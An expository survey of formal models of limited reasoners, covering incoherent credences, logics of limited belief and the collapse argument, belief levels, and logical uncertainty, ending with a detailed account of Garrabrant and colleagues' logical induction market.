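Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.8 that the kings signed their treaty in May and 0.4 that they did not. The two credences should add up to 1. One can measure her inaccuracy by squaring each credence's distance from 1 if its claim is true, or from 0 if it is false, and adding the squares.

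| Credence in May | Credence in not May | Inaccuracy if it was May | Inaccuracy if it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.980 |

Anna gets three-quarters of the available gain by going halfway to the nearest coherent credences, and she would also lose less to a clever bookmaker. If she pays a price in pounds equal to her credence for each bet that returns £1 when it wins, two bets that return exactly £1 between them cost her £1.20 at her original credences and £1.10 at the halfway ones. The direction in which she changes her credences also matters. Credences of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1 too, but if the treaty was not signed in May, they raise her inaccuracy to 1.45.

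Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe a general way to find a target for such repairs. They look for the probability distribution that differs least from a given set of estimates, as measured by, for example, binary KL-divergence. They use this method to merge conflicting expert forecasts and to work out what large language models believe. But for a large set of connected claims, finding the nearest coherent credences can be at least as hard as testing whether beliefs are consistent.

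A finite reasoner can become more accurate by repairing a few credences at a time. Suppose it finds that five of its credences are incoherent together and moves them to the nearest coherent values. Under the squared measure, its inaccuracy about those five claims falls in every possible situation and its inaccuracy about everything else stays the same, so its total inaccuracy falls even if thousands of incoherent credences remain. A more capable reasoner can find more of these repairs, and each is worth making if we ignore the time it takes.

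## Logics of limited belief: how far a reasoner must follow its own beliefs

In a puzzle of Levesque's, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Baldi and Hosni report in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) that more than 80 per cent of participants get the puzzle wrong, and most of them say they don't have enough information to tell.

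In Hintikka's model, a reasoner believes whatever is true in every world that its beliefs leave open. This model can't describe someone who believes the four facts in the puzzle but misses the answer. Anne is married in some of the open worlds and unmarried in others, but in all of them a married person is looking at an unmarried one, so the reasoner counts as believing the answer.

A better model has to leave out this belief but keep the obvious ones. People who fail the puzzle are still competent reasoners, and would say at once that somebody in the story is married. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, suggest testing a reasoner's competence by whether she can immediately answer "yes" when asked about an easy consequence of her beliefs.

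### Awareness

In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added a second condition to Hintikka's. In their logic, a reasoner knows a claim only if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible and she is *aware* of it (Halpern and Pucella, *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*). The model simply lists the claims she is aware of.

This works well when a person has never thought of something. In an example from Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Emma thinks that her car keys are nowhere in the house. It follows that they are not in the second drawer of the little cabinet by the front door. If she has never considered that drawer, the claim is true in all her open worlds but missing from her list, so she doesn't yet believe it.

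The model works less well for the puzzle about Anne. People who have just read the question are aware of the claim that a married person is looking at an unmarried one, so they again count as believing it under the model. Fagin and Halpern allowed "aware of" to be read as "able to work out", but then the list has to record which claims a person can work out, which the model was supposed to explain.

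Halpern and Pucella also describe models that replace the list with a procedure, which answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each claim. A participant might check, for each pair in the story, whether she knows that the person looking is married and the person being looked at is unmarried. She doesn't know whether Anne is married, so she gets "?" for both pairs and gives the common wrong answer. This plausibly explains the mistake, but someone has to supply a different procedure for each kind of reasoner.

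Awareness models are also little help in representing inconsistent beliefs. If the reasoner leaves even one possible world open, everything she believes is true in that world, so her beliefs are consistent. An awareness model can represent the author of the preface only by leaving no world open, and then she believes every sentence on the list.

### Impossible worlds

Another repair keeps Hintikka's rule but adds impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic. In one such world, the four facts about Jack, Anne and George are true, but the answer to the puzzle is not, because neither "Anne is married" nor "Anne is not married" is true. Someone who does not rule out this world can believe the facts without believing the answer. Contradictory claims can also be true together in an impossible world, so these models can represent the preface author's beliefs.

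If any collection of claims can make up such a world, the world can break even simple laws of logic. For example, "Jack is married and George is not" can be true in it while "Jack is married" is not. The model then allows a person to believe the first claim without believing the second or any other consequence of the first.

Logicians can instead require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, as Levesque did in his logic of explicit belief. Such logics let "Anne is married or she is not" fail to be true, so they handle the puzzle well. But the reasoner then believes everything that follows from its beliefs in the weaker logic, however long the proof. Bjerring and Skipper add that some limited reasoners don't use a weaker logic. A program that generates proofs in standard logic is not omniscient, because it runs out of time.

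A compromise seems obvious, which is to require only that the reasoner believe whatever follows easily from its beliefs.

### The collapse argument

This compromise fails. An inference is *easy* here if it takes one application of a simple rule, such as inferring q from p and "if p, then q".

1. Suppose a reasoner believes every claim that follows from its beliefs by an easy inference.
2. Let q be any claim that follows from its beliefs, however remotely.
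3. Then some proof leads from those beliefs to q through a finite series of conclusions q₁, q₂, …, qₘ, where qₘ is q and each conclusion follows by an easy inference from the beliefs and earlier conclusions.
4. The first conclusion, q₁, follows easily from the reasoner's beliefs. So by step 1, the reasoner believes q₁.
5. The second conclusion, q₂, follows easily from beliefs that include q₁. So the reasoner believes q₂.
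6. By repeating this, we find that the reasoner believes q₃, q₄ and so on up to q. It is logically omniscient.

Step 3 is true because standard systems of logic need only a few simple rules and axioms to prove everything that follows in them. So on this compromise, anyone who accepted the usual axioms of mathematics always believed Fermat's Last Theorem.

No rule is easy to apply to a sentence a million words long. But a reasoner that made every easy inference among short sentences would still know far more than any person, because a proof can run to thousands of lines without containing a long sentence.

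According to Bjerring and Skipper, Jago accepts that every reasoner short of omniscience misses some easy consequence of what it believes. He finds this bizarre, because missing something easy looks like incompetence. He answers that such oversights are never determinate, much as no particular hair marks the point at which a man becomes bald. We can truly say that someone misses the conclusion of a long proof, but not that she misses any particular easy step.

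### Counting steps

Bjerring and Skipper reject step 1 of the argument instead. They think a competent reasoner must be able to reach the easy consequences of its beliefs, but need not already believe them. In their model, a reasoner has a set of rules, R, and can easily take up to n steps, each applying one rule. It may start with any beliefs. Skipper, writing as Mattias Skipper Rasmussen, had earlier argued that the only closure principle we can expect a limited reasoner's knowledge to obey is the trivial one that whoever knows p knows p.

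Suppose R allows a person to solve the puzzle in three steps. She works out that the answer is yes if Anne is married, then that it is also yes if Anne is unmarried, and then she combines the two results. If n is 3, she doesn't believe the answer before anyone asks, but she can believe it a moment later. If n is 2, she can't easily reach it.

In the formal model, each step of reasoning can replace an impossible world that the reasoner leaves open with a fuller one, where everything true in the original is still true and so are some newly inferred claims. The reasoner can come to believe q in n steps if n such steps can replace each world it leaves open with one where q is true.

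This avoids the collapse because the steps add up. Bjerring and Skipper prove that if a reasoner can believe p after one step and "if p, then q" after two, it can believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. Only a reasoner with a very large n can therefore complete a proof with a million easy steps.

### Charging for steps

Some inferences are harder than others. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Solaki describes Alice, who knows that any card with an even number on one side is red on the other. She sees an 8 on one card and infers that its back is red. She sees that a second card is brown and should infer that the number on its back is not even. Each inference takes one step, but experiments suggest that people find the second kind harder. In Solaki's model, each rule uses a set amount of resources such as time, memory and attention, and the reasoner's capacity is limited.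 Under time pressure, Alice may have enough capacity for the first inference but not the second. She may also never have learned the second rule, in which case spare capacity won't help her.

The puzzle shows how a chain of reasoning can break off when each step uses up limited effort. Suppose a person has four units of effort, working out what follows from a supposition about Anne takes two, and combining the results takes one. The person can find that the answer is yes if Anne is married and yes if Anne is unmarried, but then has no effort left to combine the two results.

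Smets and Solaki, in *The effort of reasoning*, apply a similar model to the muddy children puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but her own. Their father says that at least one is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if she is muddy. If two are muddy, both should say "no" the first time and "yes" the second, because each can reason that if she were clean, the other muddy child would have seen no mud and said "yes" the first time. In Smets and Solaki's version, the first inference takes a child so long that she runs out of time before she can make the next.

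The muddy children puzzle requires deeper reasoning about what others know as the number of muddy children grows. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many layers of knowledge a reasoner can handle, as in "Ann knows that Ben knows that Cara is muddy". Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must be able to handle at least k − 1 layers and must know that she can. Their sufficient conditions also cover the other children, because she must be sure that somebody else reasoned deeply enough before saying they didn't know whether they were muddy. The ability to reason more deeply is therefore of limited use to a reasoner that doesn't know how deeply the others can reason.

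### Beliefs that answer questions

Hoek thinks that counting steps draws an arbitrary boundary between the inferences a reasoner makes automatically and the rest. The rules of logic don't determine whether a competent reasoner should go automatically from "p or q" to "q or p". They also don't explain why someone who believes that it is 8.30 in the evening seems already to believe that it is not yet nine, although the two sentences have no simple grammatical relation.

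He starts from a puzzle about closure that takes the form of a trilemma. We have to do one of the following:

- deny that whoever believes a claim also believes every claim logically equivalent to it;
- deny that whoever believes "p and q" also believes q;
- accept that a rational person believes everything that follows from any single one of her beliefs.

Suppose p entails q. Then p is logically equivalent to "p and q", because both are true in exactly the same worlds. If belief extends to equivalent claims, anyone who believes p also believes "p and q". If belief also extends to the parts of a conjunction, that person believes q. This proof, unlike the collapse argument, needs no long chain of inferences.

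The third option is hard to accept. Joe can rationally believe that a box contains thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs without believing that it contains 156 eggs, because he hasn't done the multiplication. The second is hardly better, since it seems very easy to believe q if one already believes "p and q". Hoek therefore takes the first, and holds that two beliefs true in exactly the same worlds can still differ because they answer different questions.

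On his account, a question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer. One question is *part* of another if every complete answer to the larger question also settles the smaller one. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?" A rational person who answers the larger question by believing that today is 13 March also believes that it is March. But someone who believes that the wall is blue need not believe that either the wall is blue or the lights are faulty, because the second belief is also about the lights.

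So the *direct* consequences of a belief are those that answer parts of its question. They don't lead to a collapse, because a part of a part is itself a part, so a reasoner that keeps moving from questions to their parts never reaches a new topic.

To reach other consequences, a reasoner has to ask more questions. People who fail the puzzle have considered who is looking at whom and whether Jack and George are married, but they haven't asked whether Anne is. Asking tells them only the trivial truth that she is married or she isn't, but once they divide the possibilities this way, the answer is obvious. Hoek lists three obstacles to asking the right question. A person may lack the necessary concepts. King William III, for example, believed that England could avoid war with France, but he could have no view about nuclear war because he had no concept of it. The question may also be too big,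 as a question about a city's whole street plan is for someone who knows only a few routes, or the person may not think of it.

Other logicians have developed the idea about concepts. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, give each sentence a topic as well as truth conditions. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, say that a person is ignorant of whether something is true if she doesn't grasp its topic or if her open worlds differ on whether it is true. This definition fits King William but not the people who fail the puzzle, because they grasp every topic in it and the answer is the same in all their open worlds.

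Hoek treats consistency as he treats closure. Rational beliefs may not contradict each other about any question they share, so nobody can rationally believe both that Jill and Jack are over 21 and that Jane and Jill are under 18. He calls such conflicts *blatant*. They differ from *opaque* ones, such as believing that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob taller than Cob, and Cob taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs share a question about one person's height and agree on it, so the conflict appears only to someone who asks about all three heights together.

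By this definition the preface author's inconsistency is opaque. Each of her statements answers its own question, and her preface belief answers the question whether they are all true, which has no part in common with any of the others. The conflict would become blatant if she considered the larger question of exactly which statements are true. That question has only four possible answers for a book of two statements, which anyone can consider, but about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ for a book of 500 independent statements, far more than the number of operations Lloyd thought the whole universe could have performed.

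This fits the intuition that a preface belief is absurd in a tiny book and sensible in a long one. But it is odd to call the author's inconsistency opaque when she can see it. The theory also implies that a more capable reasoner, able to consider the larger question for a book of 20 statements, would have to drop one of its beliefs merely because it had done so. The probability of error explains the author's position better, since it gives her a reason to keep her beliefs after she notices the conflict.

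### Belief levels

Another family of logics grades reasoners by how many suppositions they can make at once. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) studies one version. At *level 0*, a reasoner can use its explicit beliefs to rule out alternatives, as many times as it likes. For example, if it believes "p or q" and "not p", it concludes q. At *level 1*, it may also choose one thing it doesn't know, suppose each possible answer in turn, and accept whatever follows in every case. At *level 2*, it may make a second supposition within the first, and so on.

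The puzzle about Anne requires level 1, and so does an example from Chen and colleagues. In their example, Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and whichever man is her father is rich. At level 1, a reasoner can suppose in turn that each man is the father and conclude that Frank or Fred is rich.

Baldi and Hosni use *depth-bounded Boolean logics*, which have a similar scale. A reasoner at depth 0 believes no logical truths without evidence, not even that Anne either is or isn't married. Each additional level of depth lets the reasoner nest one more supposition inside the others. As the depth grows without limit, the reasoner approaches standard logic.

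These reasoners believe everything they can infer at their own level without becoming omniscient. Step 3 of the collapse argument fails for them because the level-0 rules are too weak to prove everything that follows. But the logic also assumes that a level-0 reasoner can complete chains of inference of any length, as long as they need no suppositions. A person would lose track of a thousand such steps, so levels measure only one of the things that make reasoning hard.

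Levels also determine which inconsistencies a reasoner can hold without noticing. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each voted yes or no on a proposal, which makes eight possible patterns of votes. A historian believes eight documents, each of which rules out a different one of these patterns. Her beliefs are inconsistent, though any seven of them could be true together.

1. At level 0 she can infer nothing, because every document concerns all three voters and she doesn't know how any of them voted.
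2. At level 1 she can suppose that Ada voted yes. Four documents now rule out the four ways in which Ben and Cleo could have voted. Each still concerns both of them, so she can't conclude anything about either. The same happens if she supposes that Ada voted no, or starts with Ben or Cleo. She finds no conflict.
3. At level 2 she can suppose that Ada voted yes and that Ben did too. One remaining document now implies that Cleo voted no, and another that Cleo voted yes. She reaches a contradiction for every other combination of Ada's and Ben's votes as well, so the documents can't all be right.

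A level-1 reasoner may therefore hold all eight beliefs, but a level-2 reasoner that held them would believe every claim, so it has to give one up.

The conflict is harder to find with more voters. The table gives the number of beliefs needed to rule out every pattern and the lowest level that detects the conflict. The last column gives times based on an upper limit that Chen and colleagues cite for the work needed to answer one question at level k. This limit grows as 2ᵏNᵏ⁺³, where N is the combined size of the beliefs and the question. The times assume that N is 1,000 and a computer performs a billion steps a second.

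| Voters | Beliefs that rule out every pattern | Lowest level that finds the conflict | Time limit at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 second |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 33 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 46 days |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 250 years |

These are worst cases, and a computer would deal with so few voters almost instantly, but a general guarantee has to allow for them. At any fixed level the work grows only as a power of N, which is polynomial time. Each additional level multiplies the limit by 2,000 in this example, so a reasoner a million times faster would gain less than two levels. Low levels may be enough for many purposes, and experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper support this.

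Chen and colleagues also found that if the level is part of the problem instead of being fixed in advance, deciding what a reasoner can infer at that level is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Surprisingly, this is probably harder than deciding what follows in standard logic with no limit. It is hard because the reasoner must choose its few suppositions well, and the best choice can depend on earlier ones. For example, the best second supposition might be about Ben if Ada voted yes, and about Cleo if Ada voted no.

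A level measures difficulty for only one method. A historian who noticed that eight documents each ruled out a different one of the eight patterns would find the conflict by counting, without making any suppositions.

### Who sets the level

None of these logics specifies how far a reasoner ought to follow its own beliefs. Bjerring and Skipper leave the rules and the number of steps open so that others can choose them to suit the reasoner they want to describe. Smets and Solaki object that such a model doesn't explain what determines the number of steps or why the reasoning stops there. They want psychologists to measure how much effort each inference takes people.

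Measurements could settle how far a person *can* go. Solaki thinks they also bear on what the person ought to do, because she wants a standard of rationality on which "ought" implies "can". The required level would then rise with ability, as in Cherniak's theory, so only a historian who could manage level 2 would have a duty to find the conflict among her eight documents. If a historian's duties come from her commitments instead, she has that duty even if she is limited to level 1, and the limit only excuses her for not fulfilling it.

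Hoek draws a sharper boundary, but he doesn't think rationality requires anyone to ask any particular question. A reasoner could therefore keep its inconsistencies opaque by avoiding the questions that would expose them. This resembles MacFarlane's objection that ignorance of logic shouldn't free people to believe what they like. Hoek also proves that a reasoner with views on every question would be logically omniscient, so a finite reasoner can have views on only some questions.

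People who build a reasoner can set its level. Chen and colleagues recommend this over stopping an ordinary program after a fixed time, because users can understand what a reasoner limited to two suppositions will miss. The right level presumably depends on the task, since a missed conflict matters more in the design of a bridge than in a game of Minesweeper. The logics don't measure how much a missed conflict matters, and logicians have not settled on a single logic. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), which describes software that lets students compare different logics, still lists awareness, impossible worlds and finer-grained accounts of content as alternatives for modelling limited reasoners.

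A reasoner with the preface author's beliefs would end up believing everything at any level, even level 0, because finding the contradiction takes no suppositions. In the step-counting model, she needs 499 steps to conjoin 500 statements and one more to reach an explicit contradiction, so if she can easily take only 20 steps, she can hold all 501 beliefs without reaching it. But she already knows that they conflict, and Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave open what a reasoner should do about contradictory beliefs once it has discovered them.

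## Formal models of uncertainty about logic and mathematics

A person who has not calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π should presumably have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show that the laws of probability do not allow this:

1. Suppose the digit is a 7. A calculation would then prove it, so the claim follows from the axioms of arithmetic.
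2. Given those axioms, every claim implies that the digit is a 7, including "1 + 1 = 2".
3. A coherent reasoner is at least as confident of a conclusion as of any claim that implies it. So it is at least as confident that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, and its credence in both is 1.
4. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument shows that a coherent reasoner has credence 1 that it is not.

A coherent reasoner can be uncertain about how a coin landed, but not about what a calculation would show. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about claims that logic or calculation would settle if the reasoner had enough resources. Thinking longer can reduce this uncertainty without any new observation.

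Mathematicians often have fairly definite credences in unproved statements. When Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. But they knew of no rule for how much more confident to be.

Kurt Gödel thought that one could estimate credences in mathematical claims in easy cases. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, quotes his example that for each n above 1, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th decimal digits of π is not 0. Gödel said that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as one checks it for more values of n. The logician George Boolos asked for which n the probability would pass 0.999.

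One can answer Boolos by treating the digits of π as random. After someone has checked every n up to 10, the most likely remaining exception is a run of 109 zeros between the 11th and the 121st digits, which has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁹. But this assumes that the digits behave like random ones, which is another mathematical claim the reasoner needs a credence in.

### Coherence over what a reasoner has noticed

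The earliest models keep the laws of probability but apply them only to logical relations that the reasoner has noticed. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, describe a proposal that Ian Hacking made in 1967. Hacking called a claim *personally possible* for someone who does not know that it is false. A person's credence in B may be lower than her credence in A, even if A entails B, if "A and not B" is personally possible for her. Someone who hasn't calculated a particular digit of π can therefore have credence 0.1 that it is a 7.

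Hacking refused to require that people notice even simple consequences, because he thought such requirements lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". The collapse argument supports him, since a reasoner that believed every easy consequence of its beliefs would believe all the hard ones too. But his theory allows someone to be 80 per cent confident that it is raining and 10 per cent confident that it is raining or snowing, as long as she hasn't noticed that the first implies the second.

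Hacking hoped that betting would place some constraint on a person's beliefs. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together are certain to lose her money. Suppose the digit is a 3, and Ines pays 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit knows that she will lose. Only a logically omniscient person is safe from every such bookmaker, so Hacking considered only bookmakers who know no more than the person they bet with. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that these bookmakers can exploit only the mistakes a person has already noticed, so someone who notices none of her mistakes passes Hacking's test.

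In 1983 Daniel Garber restricted the language instead. His reasoner has credences only in the sentences that matter to a particular problem and in their combinations by "and", "or" and "not". It treats "A entails B" as a simple statement whose truth it can discover. This helps explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the drift, physicists became more confident of his theory. On Garber's account, they had learned that the theory entails the observation.

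Eells objected that Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology built from its simple sentences, and even a few simple sentences can be combined into extremely complicated ones. If the problem involves 138 simple statements, the reasoner has to recognize tautologies that Cherniak's ideal computer could not have finished checking by truth table even if it had been running since the big bang.

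Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) applies the laws of probability to a finite collection of sentences and to the logical relations among them that the reasoner has established. As the reasoner deduces more, its credences must conform to more of these relations.

These proposals explain how someone can be unsure of a theorem, but they give little guidance on how unsure to be. A person who has noticed nothing relevant about the digit of π could have credence 0.9 that it is a 7 and still satisfy Hacking's conditions.

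### Credences a few steps away

Skipper and Bjerring try to describe the competence that Hacking's theory leaves out by extending their model of step-by-step reasoning from beliefs to credences. The reasoner divides its credence among possible and impossible worlds, and its credence in a claim is the total probability of the worlds where that claim is true. When a step of reasoning adds inferred claims to an impossible world, that world's probability stays the same.

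Suppose "it is raining" is true in worlds with a total probability of 0.7, but "it is raining or snowing" is true in no world. The reasoner has credence 0.7 in the first claim and 0 in the second. After one step, it can add the second claim to every world that contains the first, which raises its credence in the second to 0.7.

Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A within n steps, a reasoner that can take n steps and has credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B. Such a reasoner can also become certain of any logical truth it can prove within n steps.

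Models that use impossible worlds have to change the usual definition of conditional credence, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B to get the credence in A given B. In an impossible world, A and B may both be true while "A and B" is not. So these models count the worlds in which both claims are true, whether or not the conjunction is. For the same reason, an author's credence in the conjunction of 200 statements can be 0 even if all 200 are true in most of her worlds.

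Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that the model describes what a reasoner can infer but not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring replied with Harman's point that drawing every inference within reach would only clutter the mind. But their reply doesn't explain why being 90 per cent confident that the digit of π is a 7 still seems unreasonable, since someone with that credence has not missed an easy inference.

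### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues do set a standard for credences in claims that a reasoner cannot yet prove. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market, which works as follows:

1. **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 0.1.
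2. **Proofs.** A slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at the day's prices. It must work out its strategy for day n in a time that is polynomial in n.
4. **Valuation.** One can value a trader's cash and shares in every situation that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not".
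5. **Exploitation.** A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.
6. **The criterion.** A *logical inductor* is a computable series of daily prices that no such trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is proved, every share is worth a dollar. The trader gains 50 cents a day from then on, and it risked only what it spent before the proof. Because the trader exploits the market, a logical inductor would not set these prices.

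A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose the axioms prove "p or q" but neither p nor q. A trader buys ten shares of p at 20 cents and ten of q at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "p or q" has been proved, these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining situation.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, present this criterion as a weaker ban on Dutch books, of the kind that Hacking and Eells had called for. It limits the computing time of the bookmaker (here a trader) instead of its knowledge. The trader may therefore use patterns that the prices do not yet reflect, which answers Eells's objection to Hacking. But to exploit the market, it has to keep profiting. A program with one digit of π written into it could make money only until a proof of that digit appeared.

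### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such supply of proofs. Their algorithm simulates the traders and looks for prices at which they cannot gain much.

This would be impossible if traders could react abruptly to prices. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys the sentence below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more will profit at any price. So the definition requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

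For example, suppose two traders trade shares in one sentence at price p. The first orders 0.8 − p shares and the second orders 2(0.5 − p), where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.6, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so their orders cancel. The first trader gains 8 cents if the sentence is true and loses 12 cents if it is false, and the second trader's result is the opposite. With many traders and many sentences, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm searches for a good approximation.

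A second part of the algorithm limits how much each trader can lose. A trader that has often been right can afford larger orders, so it has more influence on later prices, while one that has lost its whole budget has none. A third part combines the traders into a single firm, adding more of them each day and giving smaller shares to those further down the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The algorithm keeps the firm's possible gain on day n below 1/2ⁿ dollars, so its total gain never exceeds a dollar and no trader can exploit the market.

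### What happens to the prices

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time.

The settled prices are also coherent. The price of every theorem approaches $1 and the price of every contradiction approaches $0. In an example from *Market Logic I*, a sentence costs 50 cents and its negation 45 cents. A trader can buy a share of each for 95 cents, and exactly one of them will be worth a dollar. If the gap persisted, the trader could repeat this trade without limit, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1.

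Logical inductors can price theorems correctly before anyone has proved them. This is harder than reaching the right price eventually, which a program could do by pricing every sentence at zero until a proof appeared and then raising its price to $1. If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, one for each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these theorems at, say, 95 cents and collect a dollar for each when its proof appeared.

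Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general, and running it on input n takes far longer than n days. A logical inductor will still come to assign a probability of nearly 1, by day n, to the claim that the output for n is 0, 1 or 2. It may not know which of the three outputs is correct, but its probabilities for them will add up to nearly 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated formulas without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe the next one before checking it.

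A similar theorem covers the digits of π. Suppose a series of digits is so far out that no efficient method can predict them better than chance, and a tenth of them are 7s. The price of "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 cents further along the series. A reasoner that kept giving such claims a credence of 0.9 would lose money to a trader that kept selling them. This explains what is wrong with the credence of 0.9 as a general policy, but it does not rule out that credence for one particular digit.

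### Trust in short proofs

Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent theory of arithmetic from proving its own consistency, but a logical inductor that gets its proofs from the theory can come to trust the theory. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If the theory is consistent, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the claim that the theory has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. If f(n) = 10ⁿ, the claim for day 100 covers proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than anyone could write down.

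The price of the general claim that the theory is consistent never approaches $1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it. To explain why such prices stay away from both $0 and $1, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that starts with a dollar. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price approached $0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for at most a dollar. Since no proof would rule out that each share is worth a dollar, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price cannot approach $1.

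Garrabrant and colleagues admit that trust in short proofs is not impressive alone, because a program could get the same result by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists such theories, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is consistent approaches zero as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

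### A book of 200 unproved statements

Suppose a reasoner publishes a book of 200 arithmetical statements every day. It has not yet proved or disproved any of them, and it prices each statement at 99 cents. What should it charge for the conjunction of all 200?

Coherence allows the conjunction any price from zero to 99 cents, the price of the first statement. The logical induction criterion doesn't enforce this range on any particular day. If the conjunction cost 99.5 cents, a trader could sell it, buy the first statement for 99 cents and keep the half cent. This trade can't lose money, because the first statement must be true if the conjunction is. But the criterion rules out only unlimited gains, and the gain from this trade is limited. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market that, after 17 days, prices a conjunction at 12 cents and one of its parts at 1 cent. They also prove that a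 logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so one could set every price to zero on day 23 without violating the criterion.

The criterion does forbid repeating the same exploitable mistake forever. If the conjunction kept costing half a cent more than one of its parts, the trader could make this trade every day and gain without limit. So for any fixed amount, there is a day after which the conjunction never costs more than any of its parts by that amount.

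The price ends up somewhere between zero and 99 cents, depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an efficient program writes the books, the proofs eventually settle every statement, and no efficient method can tell in advance which statements are false. In each row of the table, 99 per cent of statements are true in the long run.

| How errors occur | Price of the conjunction approaches | Price of the preface belief approaches |
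|---|---|---|
| One book in 100 is entirely false | $0.99 | $0.01 |
| Each statement is false independently of the others | $0.13 | $0.87 |
| Every book contains exactly two false statements | $0 | $1 |

In the last two rows, the reasoner is confident of each statement and also confident that the book contains an error. Like the preface author, it expects an error because of the record of earlier books. The logic student, who can make only logical errors, could be modest for the same reason.

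The reasoner should not expect its confidence in any particular statement to fall. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices come to match its expectations of its later prices. A statement priced at 99 cents has a 99 per cent chance of rising to $1 and a 1 per cent chance of falling to zero, so its expected later price is still 99 cents. The reasoner can therefore expect about two of the 200 statements to turn out false without expecting any particular one to be false.

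Its uncertainty about a given book is temporary, because proofs eventually settle every statement in it and the prices then go to $0 or $1. But there is always a newer book whose statements have not yet been proved or disproved.

These results also show that a weaker form of the threshold bound holds without logical omniscience. The bound implies that a reasoner with coherent credences can't have a credence above 2/3 in each of three claims that cannot all be true. On any one day, a logical inductor could price all three at 99 cents. But if an efficient program generates one such trio each day, the three prices can't keep adding up to noticeably more than $2. So from some day on, at least one claim in each new trio costs no more than about 67 cents.

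### Judging choices instead of prices

A logical inductor does not decide what to do, or even which questions to think about. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests one way to use its prices. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If one can't prove what the other will do, it could use the price of "the other program cooperates" as its degree of confidence. It would still need a way to turn that confidence into a choice.

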